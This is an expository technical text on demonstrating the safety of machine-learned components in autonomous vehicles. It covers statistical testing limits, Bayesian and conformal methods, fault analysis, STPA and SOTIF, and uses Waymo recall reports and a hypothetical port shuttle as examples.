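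The benefit of redundancy depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, which vote once a second, and each version fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that two fail together in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as 10⁻². Butler and Finelli point out that establishing independence at this level takes as much testing as establishing the reliability of the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A shuttle with two pedestrian detectors has the same problem, especially if the developer trained both on similar images.

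Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely receive input. For a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so the same calculation gives over a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, covered more kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and found that each kind reached a limit as the requirement became stricter. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but these were often still several orders of magnitude short of what real applications demanded. Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*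 (2011) they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers already know about similar systems.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. If 100 computers each simulated the shuttle at 1,000 times real speed, they would cover 30 million hours in less than two weeks. But as Littlewood and Strigini observe, confidence in the failure-rate claim then depends on the accuracy of the test harness and the method used to check the results. An error in how the simulator models port workers stepping out from behind containers would affect all 30 million hours.

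Some people have used these results to defend certifying software without a failure rate, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They say that good practice is evidence for the probability that a program contains no relevant faults, and that engineers should state that probability and collect data on it. This could work for the shuttle's brake controller, but not for the pedestrian detector, because the developer has already counted some misses and knows that it is not perfect.

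### Miles for road vehicles

Road vehicles have a less strict target, because human drivers kill people far more often than 10⁻⁹ times an hour. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used US rates for 2013 to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they match or beat human drivers.

| What the test has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
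|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is really 20 per cent lower (with an 80 per cent chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row comes from the zero-failure rule, since 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

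*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper on how many miles "Vision Zero" would need, criticises the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo models for using a bell curve when crashes are few. The approximation does fail when the count is near zero, but this matters little for RAND's largest figures. Over 11 billion miles, even the safer fleet would have about 99 deaths, enough for a bell curve to describe the count well.

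A more practical objection is that the fleet could be much larger than a hundred cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A large manufacturer could do this, but the cars would be carrying customers the whole time, so the evidence would arrive long after the authority had to decide whether to allow them on the road.

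### What prior knowledge can save

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the earlier analyses leave out everything engineers know before a road test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results. The result depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts by treating every rate as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free.

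Few engineers can honestly state a full prior distribution for the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³, an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

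A simple version shows how much testing this saves. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any test, that the shuttle's rate of serious injuries is at most ε, and wants to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, because a system that barely misses the target is the hardest one to expose. After n hours without an injury, the confidence reaches 95 per cent when

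n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε).

Let p be 10⁻⁷ and ε be 10⁻⁸ per hour. If θ is 90 per cent, the shuttle needs 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure rule. If θ is 80 per cent, it needs 17 million. At 50 per cent it needs 33 million, so the prior does not reduce the testing required. A large reduction requires an assessor who was nearly convinced at the start. Even then, ten shuttles would need 166 years to complete the 8.3 million hours.

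If a single injury occurs during the test, the assessor's confidence falls to zero. This happens because the most pessimistic prior now places the favourable share θ at an injury rate of zero, which the injury disproves. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a lower bound that the true injury rate is certain not to fall below.

So much depends on where θ comes from. Zhao, Robu and colleagues expect substantial advantages if the design itself gives strong grounds to expect safety. A controller formally verified to always brake for a reported person would provide such grounds. A neural network's good scores on test images provide much weaker grounds, because nobody has a long record of similar networks whose scores held up over millions of hours. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, says that a formal argument of this kind can expose an outlandish claim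 and can sometimes support a more modest one, once somebody has gathered the evidence it turns out to require.

### When the same scenario can pass and fail

In all these calculations a trial is a single event that passes or fails. If the component is stochastic, like the shuttle's language model, the same scenario can do both. Each scenario x then has its own failure probability p(x), and the overall failure probability is the average over the operating profile:

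P = Σ π(x) × p(x),

where π(x) is the share of trips on which scenario x occurs. For a deterministic component, every p(x) is 0 or 1. The formula is the same for both, and so is the zero-failure rule. If a tester draws a new scenario from the operating profile for each run, every run fails with probability P, whatever mix of p(x) lies behind it. Randomness in the component adds nothing to the number of runs needed to bound the average.

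Randomness in a component increases the number of test runs needed for any particular scenario. If a language model outputs "proceed" one time in a hundred when a child is standing behind a container, the tester needs 299 runs of that scenario for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

A tester with a fixed number of runs therefore has to choose between more scenarios and more repeats. Suppose one scenario in a thousand is fragile and fails half the time, while the others never fail, so that P is 0.0005. If the tester runs 10,000 different scenarios once each, the chance of seeing no failure is less than 1 per cent. With 100 scenarios run 100 times each, the chance is 90 per cent, because the sample probably contains no fragile scenario. Running a new scenario always improves the estimate of the average more than repeating an old one.

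However, new scenarios cost more. On a test track, someone has to move the containers and place the dummy, while a repeat only takes another drive. If a new scenario costs C times as much as a run, the number of repeats that gives the most precise estimate for the money is about

r = √(C × W ÷ B),

where W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures how much results vary within a scenario, and B is the variance of p(x) between scenarios. In the example W and B are almost equal, so a new scenario that costs 25 times as much as a run justifies about five repeats. For a deterministic component W is zero and repeats are pointless.

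An average can also hide a high failure rate in one scenario. If the shuttle passes an awkward crossing ten times an hour and fails there 1 per cent of the time, it fails there once every ten hours on average, however well it does elsewhere. For known dangers like this, the developer needs a limit on p(x) itself and enough repeated tests to support it.

Randomness causes the most trouble in regression tests, because developers usually expect every recorded scenario to pass. If a test has 1,000 scenarios and each fails 1 per cent of the time, about ten fail on each run, and which ten changes from run to run. Many software teams handle unreliable tests by rerunning failures and accepting a later pass. If a team allows three attempts, a scenario that fails half the time would still pass 87.5 per cent of the time. Storing the seed makes each result repeatable, but a pass then covers only one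 of very many possible sequences of random numbers.

The developer can set a limit on the number of failures instead of demanding a pass. Suppose a scenario may fail at most 5 times in 300 runs. A version that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of meeting this limit, and a version that fails 5 per cent of the time almost never meets it. Smaller changes take more runs to detect. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 1,800 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent. For a deterministic component, one run of each version would show whether the result had changed.

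### From a hazard rate to a target for the network

The shuttle's limit applies to serious injuries, but the developer of the detector needs a limit on misses. The two are connected by

miss probability per encounter ≤ detector's share of the limit ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that a miss causes serious injury),

where an encounter means that a person is in the shuttle's path. Suppose the detector gets half of the 10⁻⁷ per hour, the shuttle has two encounters an hour, and one miss in ten ends in serious injury because people usually step aside. The detector may then miss a person in at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Demonstrating that takes 12 million encounters without a miss, or 6 million hours.

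The developer can use the last factor in the formula to relax the requirement on the detector. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same gap between what tests can show and what avionics requires, and questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. If another part of the shuttle caught 99 of every 100 misses, the detector could miss a hundred times as many people and the shuttle would still meet its limit.

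An encounter also lasts for many camera images, so the detector gets more than one chance. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a case from aviation, a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The neural network gets 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, which is one in 5,000. If m is the probability of a miss in each image, and the misses are independent, the system misses the sign with probability

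P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

The probability that the system misses a sign reaches the limit of one in 5,000 when m, the fraction of images in which the network misses the sign, is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for m at 0.1, which gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. By this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

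But the misses are not independent, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system misses one sign in ten. Much weaker dependence is still too much. If low sun hides the sign on one taxi operation in a thousand, and the network then misses it in every image, that alone makes the system fail five times as often as permitted, although the miss rate per image rises only from 10 to 10.09 per cent.

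Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the binomial formula only to set requirements. The developer has to verify them with realistic sequences of images, and the low-sun example shows why testing single images is not a substitute. Under the zero-failure rule, a developer would need about 15,000 complete approaches to a sign, under independent conditions, without missing one. That is a lot of taxiing but not an absurd amount, because a failure of the system counts as minor, since the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves.

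### Bounds for data the network has not seen

A measured miss rate differs from the true one by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. For N independent samples,

P(|true rate − measured rate| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

With a million samples and 95 per cent confidence, the tolerance t is 0.00136, or about 0.14 percentage points. The inequality holds for any network and any operating profile, provided the samples come from that profile. For the sign detector, Pai sets a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence and calculates that this requires 26,393 images.

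Hoeffding's limit is loose when failures are rare because of that generality. A million independent samples without a failure show, by the zero-failure rule, that the rate is below 0.0003 per cent. Hoeffding's limit is more than 400 times as high, because it allows for as much scatter as a failure rate of 50 per cent would produce. Independence is again hard to achieve. A camera that takes ten images a second collects a million in 28 hours, but at two encounters an hour those images would cover only about 56 encounters.

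The formula applies only to samples that were not used to train the network. The error rate measured on training images is too low, because training adjusts the weights to fit those images. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the network can do on new data. The simplest way to get one is to require that Hoeffding's inequality hold at once for all K networks that training could have produced, which replaces the 2 in front with 2K. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible versions. With a million training images, t is 167 percentage points, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway.

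Researchers have found tighter bounds, many of which depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. The *MLEAP Final Report* lists misunderstood generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls in developing a network, and notes that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who picked the network with the best value of such a measure would tend to get one that generalises worse. EASA (2024) asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees, which can support the safety case, and to check the expected bounds on the test data. For a large network, a bound calculated directly from independent test data seems the more dependable way to meet these requests.

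Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each output instead of limiting a failure rate. Suppose the shuttle's detector estimates the distance to a person, and the developer has 999 images with measured distances. The developer calculates the error for each image, sorts the errors by size and takes the 990th. The next estimate will be off by no more than this amount with a probability of at least 99 per cent, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 990 of them it is no larger than the chosen one. The argument needs no assumption about how the network works. Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), whose work Pai cites, use conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks.

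The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 images would be equally likely in any order. Images drawn at random from the same year of operation satisfy this. If the 999 come from summer and the new one from a foggy morning in November, the new error probably belongs near the top of the ranking, and the guarantee no longer holds. Consecutive images from one encounter aren't exchangeable either. Even when the images are exchangeable, the 99 per cent is an average over all scenes, so the margin may be too small in most rainy scenes if it is generous in the rest. The method also still needs large samples, since a margin that fails at most once in a million estimates requires at least 999,999 measured distances.

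### After a software update

Developers of autonomous vehicles update their software constantly, as Waymo did during the 51 months of public road tests that Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied. The researchers applied growth models to the occasions when a human driver took over, and concluded that the models could help plan tests, provided someone checks and recalibrates the predictions. This is a much smaller claim than the one Butler and Finelli rejected, because drivers took over often enough to provide data and the researchers did not have to extrapolate to extremely rare events.

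Developers should not have to discard all earlier evidence after each update, but to keep using it they need to argue that the update has not made the system worse. Suppose a developer has 95 per cent confidence that the old version meets its limit, and 99 per cent confidence that an update has not made it worse. The developer can then have at least 94 per cent confidence in the new version. After ten such updates, that confidence may have fallen to 85 per cent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) both build on research into such arguments, which includes methods for predicting a changed system's reliability from its record before the change.

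For conventional software, engineers can often support the 99 per cent figure by tracing which functions a change affects. Retraining a network can alter every weight, which leaves no unaffected part to identify. The new detector may do better on average but still miss a person the old one reported. A regression test on recorded images can reveal such a case. This kind of test works less well for the language model than for the detector, because if the model had chosen a different manoeuvre, the camera would have recorded different images from then on.

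### What fleet crash data can support

Crash records come from real traffic, which answers the doubts about simulators, but they need enough miles and a fair comparison. An early fleet illustrates both problems. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes. Treating the counts as Poisson-distributed, which is the usual model for rare independent events, gives these intervals:

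| Outcome | Google's count | Rate per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent interval | American drivers, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 11 | 846 (422 to 1,514) | 382, including an estimate of unreported crashes |
| Crash severe enough to report | 4 | 308 (84 to 788) | 190 reported |
| Crash with injury | 2 | 154 (19 to 556) | 77 reported injuries |
| Death | 0 | 0 (0 to 284) | 1.09 |

The interval for deaths is too wide to be useful, since it reaches 260 times the human rate. For injuries and reportable crashes, the human rate lies inside the interval, so the cars could have been better or worse than people. Only the first row seems to show a difference, and it suggests that the cars crashed more often.

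Concluding that Google's cars crash more often than human drivers would be wrong, or at least premature, because Google counted every contact, while human drivers leave an unknown number of minor crashes unreported. Blanco and colleagues (2016) instead compared the fleet with naturalistic data, which researchers collect by observing people in everyday driving. They found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but they could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Google's records also describe cars with a trained driver ready to take over, not cars operating alone.

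Fleets have since driven much further, some of them with nobody at the wheel, which changes the claims their mileage can support. Over 100 million miles, drivers at the 2013 American average would cause 77 reported injuries. If a fleet caused 40, the 95 per cent interval would run from 29 to 54, and the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. Human drivers would cause an average of only 1.09 deaths over the same distance, and about a third of the time they would cause none. A fleet with no deaths over 100 million miles has therefore not shown that it kills fewer people. Nor can its operator assume that deaths fall by the same share as injuries, because a rare error at high speed could add deaths without adding many injuries.

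Whether the 40 injuries support a safety claim then depends on the human injury rate they are compared with. The national average includes motorways, old cars, drunk drivers and icy roads. A fleet that works in a few sunny cities needs to be compared with human drivers on the same streets, at similar hours, using the same definition of an injury. The result would hold for those streets and for the software versions that drove them. The port's developer could learn from such a record that a camera-based system can be safe among pedestrians, but would still have to count encounters on the shuttle's own route.

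## Failure modes that cannot be listed

A tester can count misses without knowing what causes them, but an engineer who knows the causes can design a protection against each one before anyone gets hurt. For mechanical parts, engineers have two established ways of listing causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each part and works out what its failures would do to the vehicle. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could produce it.

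### The list for a brake valve

Suppose springs press the shuttle's brakes on and compressed air holds them off. To stop, the brake controller cuts the current to a valve, which opens and lets the air out. An FMEA lists the valve's failure modes, the distinct ways in which it can fail to do its job:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the shuttle | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays closed | Dirt or corrosion jams the moving part | Brakes do not come on | A second valve |
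| Opens slowly or only partly | Wear, debris, thickened grease | Longer stopping distance | A timed test every morning |
| Opens without a command | Broken wire or burnt-out coil | Unexpected stop | Handrails for passengers |
| Leaks | Worn seal | Brakes drag and eventually stop the shuttle | A pressure sensor |

The fault tree for "the brakes do not come on" has an "or" at the top, because the brakes fail if either the controller fails to cut the current or both valves stay closed. For rare independent events, engineers add the probabilities at an "or" and multiply them at an "and". If each valve stays closed once in 100,000 commands, the probability that both do is 10⁻¹⁰. If the controller fails with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the total is also about 10⁻⁸ per command. But dirt in the shared air supply can jam both valves at once. If that has a probability of 10⁻⁷, the true total is about 1.1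 × 10⁻⁷, about eleven times the figure calculated without dirt.

Engineers can list nearly all the failure modes of a valve. It has perhaps a dozen parts, which jam, wear, crack or corrode in well-understood ways. It only lets air out, so it can only fail by releasing too much or too little, too early or too late. Manufacturers have also inspected failed valves for decades, so a failure mode that the first analysts overlooked has probably turned up since. According to Lee and colleagues, a classical safety case relies on the analysis having covered all the hazards.

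### Why the list stays open for a learned component

One common explanation is that learned components have no full specification. An analyst doing an FMEA needs to know what a part should do, because a failure is a departure from that. The detector's high-level requirement is enough to classify a miss as a failure, but it does little to help the analyst find causes because nobody can break it down into smaller requirements.

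Ordinary complex software often lacks a full specification too. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes stress tests of robot software that used no machine learning. A command to move a joint to an infinite angle made a robot windmill dangerously. Other programs acted on out-of-date data, or failed when the clock jumped backwards, a case that presumably no requirement covered. But once engineers know about such a gap, they can write the missing requirement and trace it to the code, which they can't do with a network's weights.

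Conventional software can also have too many possible inputs to test. A brake controller that reads three 16-bit numbers has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take about nine years. Engineers can still analyse it because the code treats large groups of inputs alike. If it brakes harder whenever the pressure is below a threshold, a tester can concentrate on values close to the threshold. A neural network that processes images also divides its inputs into regions, but there can be far too many regions to test one by one, and nobody knows which images share a region.

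Neural networks differ more from conventional software in what triggers their failures. Koopman shows detectors that missed a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Such a system would be dangerous in a port, where staff wear high-visibility vests. "Yellow clothing" is also a rough description of the trigger, because it omits the shade, the amount of yellow and the background. A trigger such as an invisible change to a few pixels has no everyday description. Conventional software can have obscure triggers too, such as two processes that finish in an unexpected order, but an engineer who finds the faulty line can usually work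 out exactly when it fails.

A fault tree for a learned component can trace an accident to operating conditions instead of broken parts. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built a tree for a neural object detector in a self-parking car. It starts from a collision with a pedestrian and ends in conditions such as fog, lighting and sun angle. They then used simulation runs to learn where safe conditions end. Taken at face value, one pair of learned rules puts the car inside its operational design domain in heavy rain at over 57 km/h if visibility is below 2.6 kilometres, and outside it if the air is clearer. An engineer would have expected the opposite. The rules may reflect a quirk of the simulation runs or a real weakness of the detector, and the rules alone don't show which.

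Open-ended output is a problem for the language model but not for the detector, which can output only boxes and positions. The language model can output "proceed unless the driver of the truck waves", which the shuttle cannot carry out. This problem is largely new to vehicles, because conventional control software normally sends messages in a fixed format. The developer can remove it by choosing a different output format.

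Some of the difficulty comes from removing the human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards concentrate on specific, identified hazards and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. That person could deal with situations nobody had identified. A driverless vehicle needs its own way of handling them, even if engineers wrote all of its software by hand.

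### Failures on public roads

Recent recalls of driverless cars show how such failures arise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes the reports that manufacturers must file. These reports give the manufacturer's own explanation, and nobody outside the company can check which hazards it had listed.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew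 of 12 citations and no collisions.

An FMEA that examined one feature at a time could easily have missed this failure, because it arose from a new prediction method interacting with an old courtesy rule. Mileage did not rule it out either. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles came before the release that caused the problem.

In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix for robotaxis improperly passing school buses. The following January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin, Texas. Waymo said that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers. In November 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because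 most of the incidents had happened after it was installed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain without changing how the software responds to water.

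Construction zones proved harder to fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports six events in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software in June. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on later filings, reports that 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

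The later filings also describe a collision. A car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain the signal while the officer was hidden. Other companies have had similar problems. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports one at Zoox.

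Human drivers are familiar with school buses, floods, roadworks and traffic officers, so an analyst could have listed each situation. Listing the ways the software went wrong in them would have been much harder.

### Listing failures by their effect

If an analyst can't list the causes of a detector's failures, it may still be possible to list everything that can be wrong with its output. The shuttle's detector reports people and their positions. Comparing those reports with the people who are really there gives five kinds of error:

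| Error | Limit for the shuttle | Effect beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no report of a real person | Every person within 20 metres reported | The shuttle does not brake |
| False: a report with no person there | Few enough that sudden stops stay rare | Standing passengers may fall |
| Misplaced: a report in the wrong position | At most half a metre off | The shuttle passes too close, or treats a person in its path as beside it |
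| Late: a report that comes too slowly | At most one second | The shuttle cannot stop in time |
| Unstable: a report that comes and goes | No loss while the person is within 20 metres | The shuttle starts moving again |

The limit on delay follows from the braking distance. At 5 m/s, with gentle braking at 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 6.25 metres to stop. If a person stands 20 metres ahead, subtracting the braking distance, 2 metres of clearance and half a metre for position error leaves 11.25 metres, which the shuttle covers in 2.25 seconds. The language model produces a decision only once a second, and the brake controller needs up to 0.2 seconds, so the detector has about one second left.

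Stability needs its own limit because a detector with a good average can still fail in a dangerous pattern. Suppose the shuttle brakes only after the detector has found a person in three consecutive images. If the detector repeatedly finds someone in two images and misses them in the next, it succeeds in 67 per cent of images but the shuttle never brakes.

If a report contains only positions and the developer has set limits for a match, the table covers every way the report can be wrong. An additional output, such as a person's walking direction, would need another row. The collision at the junction fits the last row, although few analysts would have thought of an officer hidden by crossing traffic. A shuttle that keeps a person on its list for several seconds after losing sight of them is protected against many such cases, whatever hid the person.

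The bottom level of the shuttle's fault tree can list these five errors instead of broken parts. Their rates then have to come from tests, because the tree lists no causes for them and so has no component failure rates to combine.

### Starting from unsafe commands

A list of detection errors would not have included the school bus problem, because the cars had detected the buses. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands that control a system. For each command, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for ways the system could do any of these things, including when every part works as designed.

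For Waymo's cars, one entry would have been "drive on while a school bus has its stop arm out". An analyst could write this down without foreseeing a change to the prediction method. To look for causes, the analyst would have to check everything that can end a wait, including the rule about not blocking buses. This is easy to see in hindsight. The list of commands is short and the four questions are fixed, but analysts can still fail to think of a situation in which a command would be wrong.

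*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba et al., 2023) uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for situations that trigger hazards under ISO 21448. This road-vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise without any part breaking.

### Known and unknown scenarios

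ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses people near the west gate when the sun is low. Until someone discovers this, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. If a test run on a sunny evening reveals the problem, the scenario becomes known, and developers can make it safe by fixing the detector or banning the shuttle from driving there at that hour. Developers try to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and they have to search for the unknown ones.

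*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the steps. The developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, then looks for functional insufficiencies (gaps in the specification or limits in performance) and the triggering conditions that expose them. If the estimated risk is acceptable, the developer tests the known unsafe scenarios and searches for unknown ones. If the risk fails to meet the criteria at any stage, the developer modifies the system. After release, field monitoring feeds new findings back into the process.

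Statistics can help with the search. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for scenes that depart from what the known conditions predict. If there are more of these than chance would explain, the method attributes the excess to a new triggering condition and adds it to the model. This can reveal a problem that nobody has named yet, but only if the problem occurs in the recorded data.

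*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) questions whether developers can always afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all the evidence about known ones is good. The length of a catalogue does not show how many scenarios are missing from it, because ten thousand known scenarios could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction.

### Six manoeuvres instead of free text

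The developer can let the shuttle's language model read free text but not write it. Suppose the model can give only six answers: proceed, slow to walking pace, stop and wait, pass an obstacle on the left, pass it on the right, or stop and call the control room. A conventional program carries out each manoeuvre, and a fixed rule determines when it is allowed. "Proceed", for example, is allowed only if no reported person is within stopping distance of the shuttle's path. If the rule forbids the model's choice, the shuttle stops.

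The developer can now go through all 30 possible mistakes, five for each of the six right answers. If the model chooses "proceed" when it should wait for a reported person, the rule blocks it. If it waits when it should proceed, the result is usually a delay. Waiting therefore sounds safe, but by going through the list the developer finds that a truck could hit the stationary shuttle at one of the two vehicle crossings. One remedy is to keep the shuttle from entering a crossing until the far side is clear.

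The 36 possible pairs of consecutive choices include the dangerous switch between left and right, so a further rule makes the shuttle stop before changing sides. The developer must also decide what happens if no answer arrives in time.

One way to ensure that the model always gives one of the six answers is to ignore the scores of all other tokens, but this can hide a near-refusal to answer. Suppose the unrestricted model would give a probability of 97 per cent to tokens that begin a sentence such as "I cannot tell what is ahead", 2 per cent to "proceed" and 1 per cent to the other five manoeuvres together. Excluding all other tokens raises the probability of "proceed" to 67 per cent, and the record no longer shows that the model nearly refused. The developer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the six answers before excluding the other tokens, and stopping the shuttle if the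 total is low.

The restriction makes it possible to list every output, but not every situation in which the system must choose one. Waymo's cars were also allowed to choose between waiting and driving on, and they chose wrongly next to a school bus. The shuttle's rules can prevent such an error only if they cover the relevant fact and the detector reports it.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

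A developer can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear without knowing what they are. Suppose the shuttle's developer has recorded 1,000 detector errors and sorted them into types, such as "person half hidden by a container". If 60 of the types have occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives

P(next error is of a new type) ≈ N₁ ÷ n = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6 per cent,

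where N₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of errors.

We can see why by picking one of the 1,000 errors at random and treating it as the latest. It would be new only if none of the other 999 were of the same type, which is true of exactly 60 errors, or 6 per cent. The formula does not estimate how many types are missing. The 6 per cent could come from ten unseen types or from ten thousand much rarer ones.

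If the 1,000 errors took 5,000 operating hours, an error occurs every five hours and a new type about every 83 hours. Suppose one in a thousand of these new errors seriously injures someone. Unlisted types alone would then cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, which is 120 times the shuttle's limit.

The estimate assumes that future errors come from the same mix as past ones. After the port installs a new crane, changes the colour of its vests or retrains the detector, the 6 per cent estimate applies only to the earlier conditions.

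The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the types. If every error counts as its own type because no two images are identical, the formula gives 100 per cent. If the developer uses only the five errors in the detection table, each will soon have occurred more than once and the formula gives zero, although the detector is no safer. Someone who sorts the errors after seeing them can move the estimate in either direction, perhaps without meaning to. It's better to set the sorting rules beforehand and have someone with no stake in the result do the sorting.

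The formula does not account for severity. The assumption that one new error in a thousand causes a serious injury came from outside the formula, and the data can't support that figure for types of error nobody has seen. Koopman compares the problem to the Powerball lottery. A record of a million tickets will probably include neither the grand prize nor a million-dollar prize, though the largest prizes matter most to players. Similarly, the developer's 60 rare errors may all have been harmless, but an unseen type could still be fatal.

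### The heavy tail

In his 2018 talk, Koopman used two imaginary cases to show why fixing failures one by one might not work. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
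| Seen during the test | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Far more than before, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare events together make up a large share of the total. In the right-hand column, a thousand successful repairs improve the vehicle by only 1 per cent. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicle and fixing each failure as it occurs.

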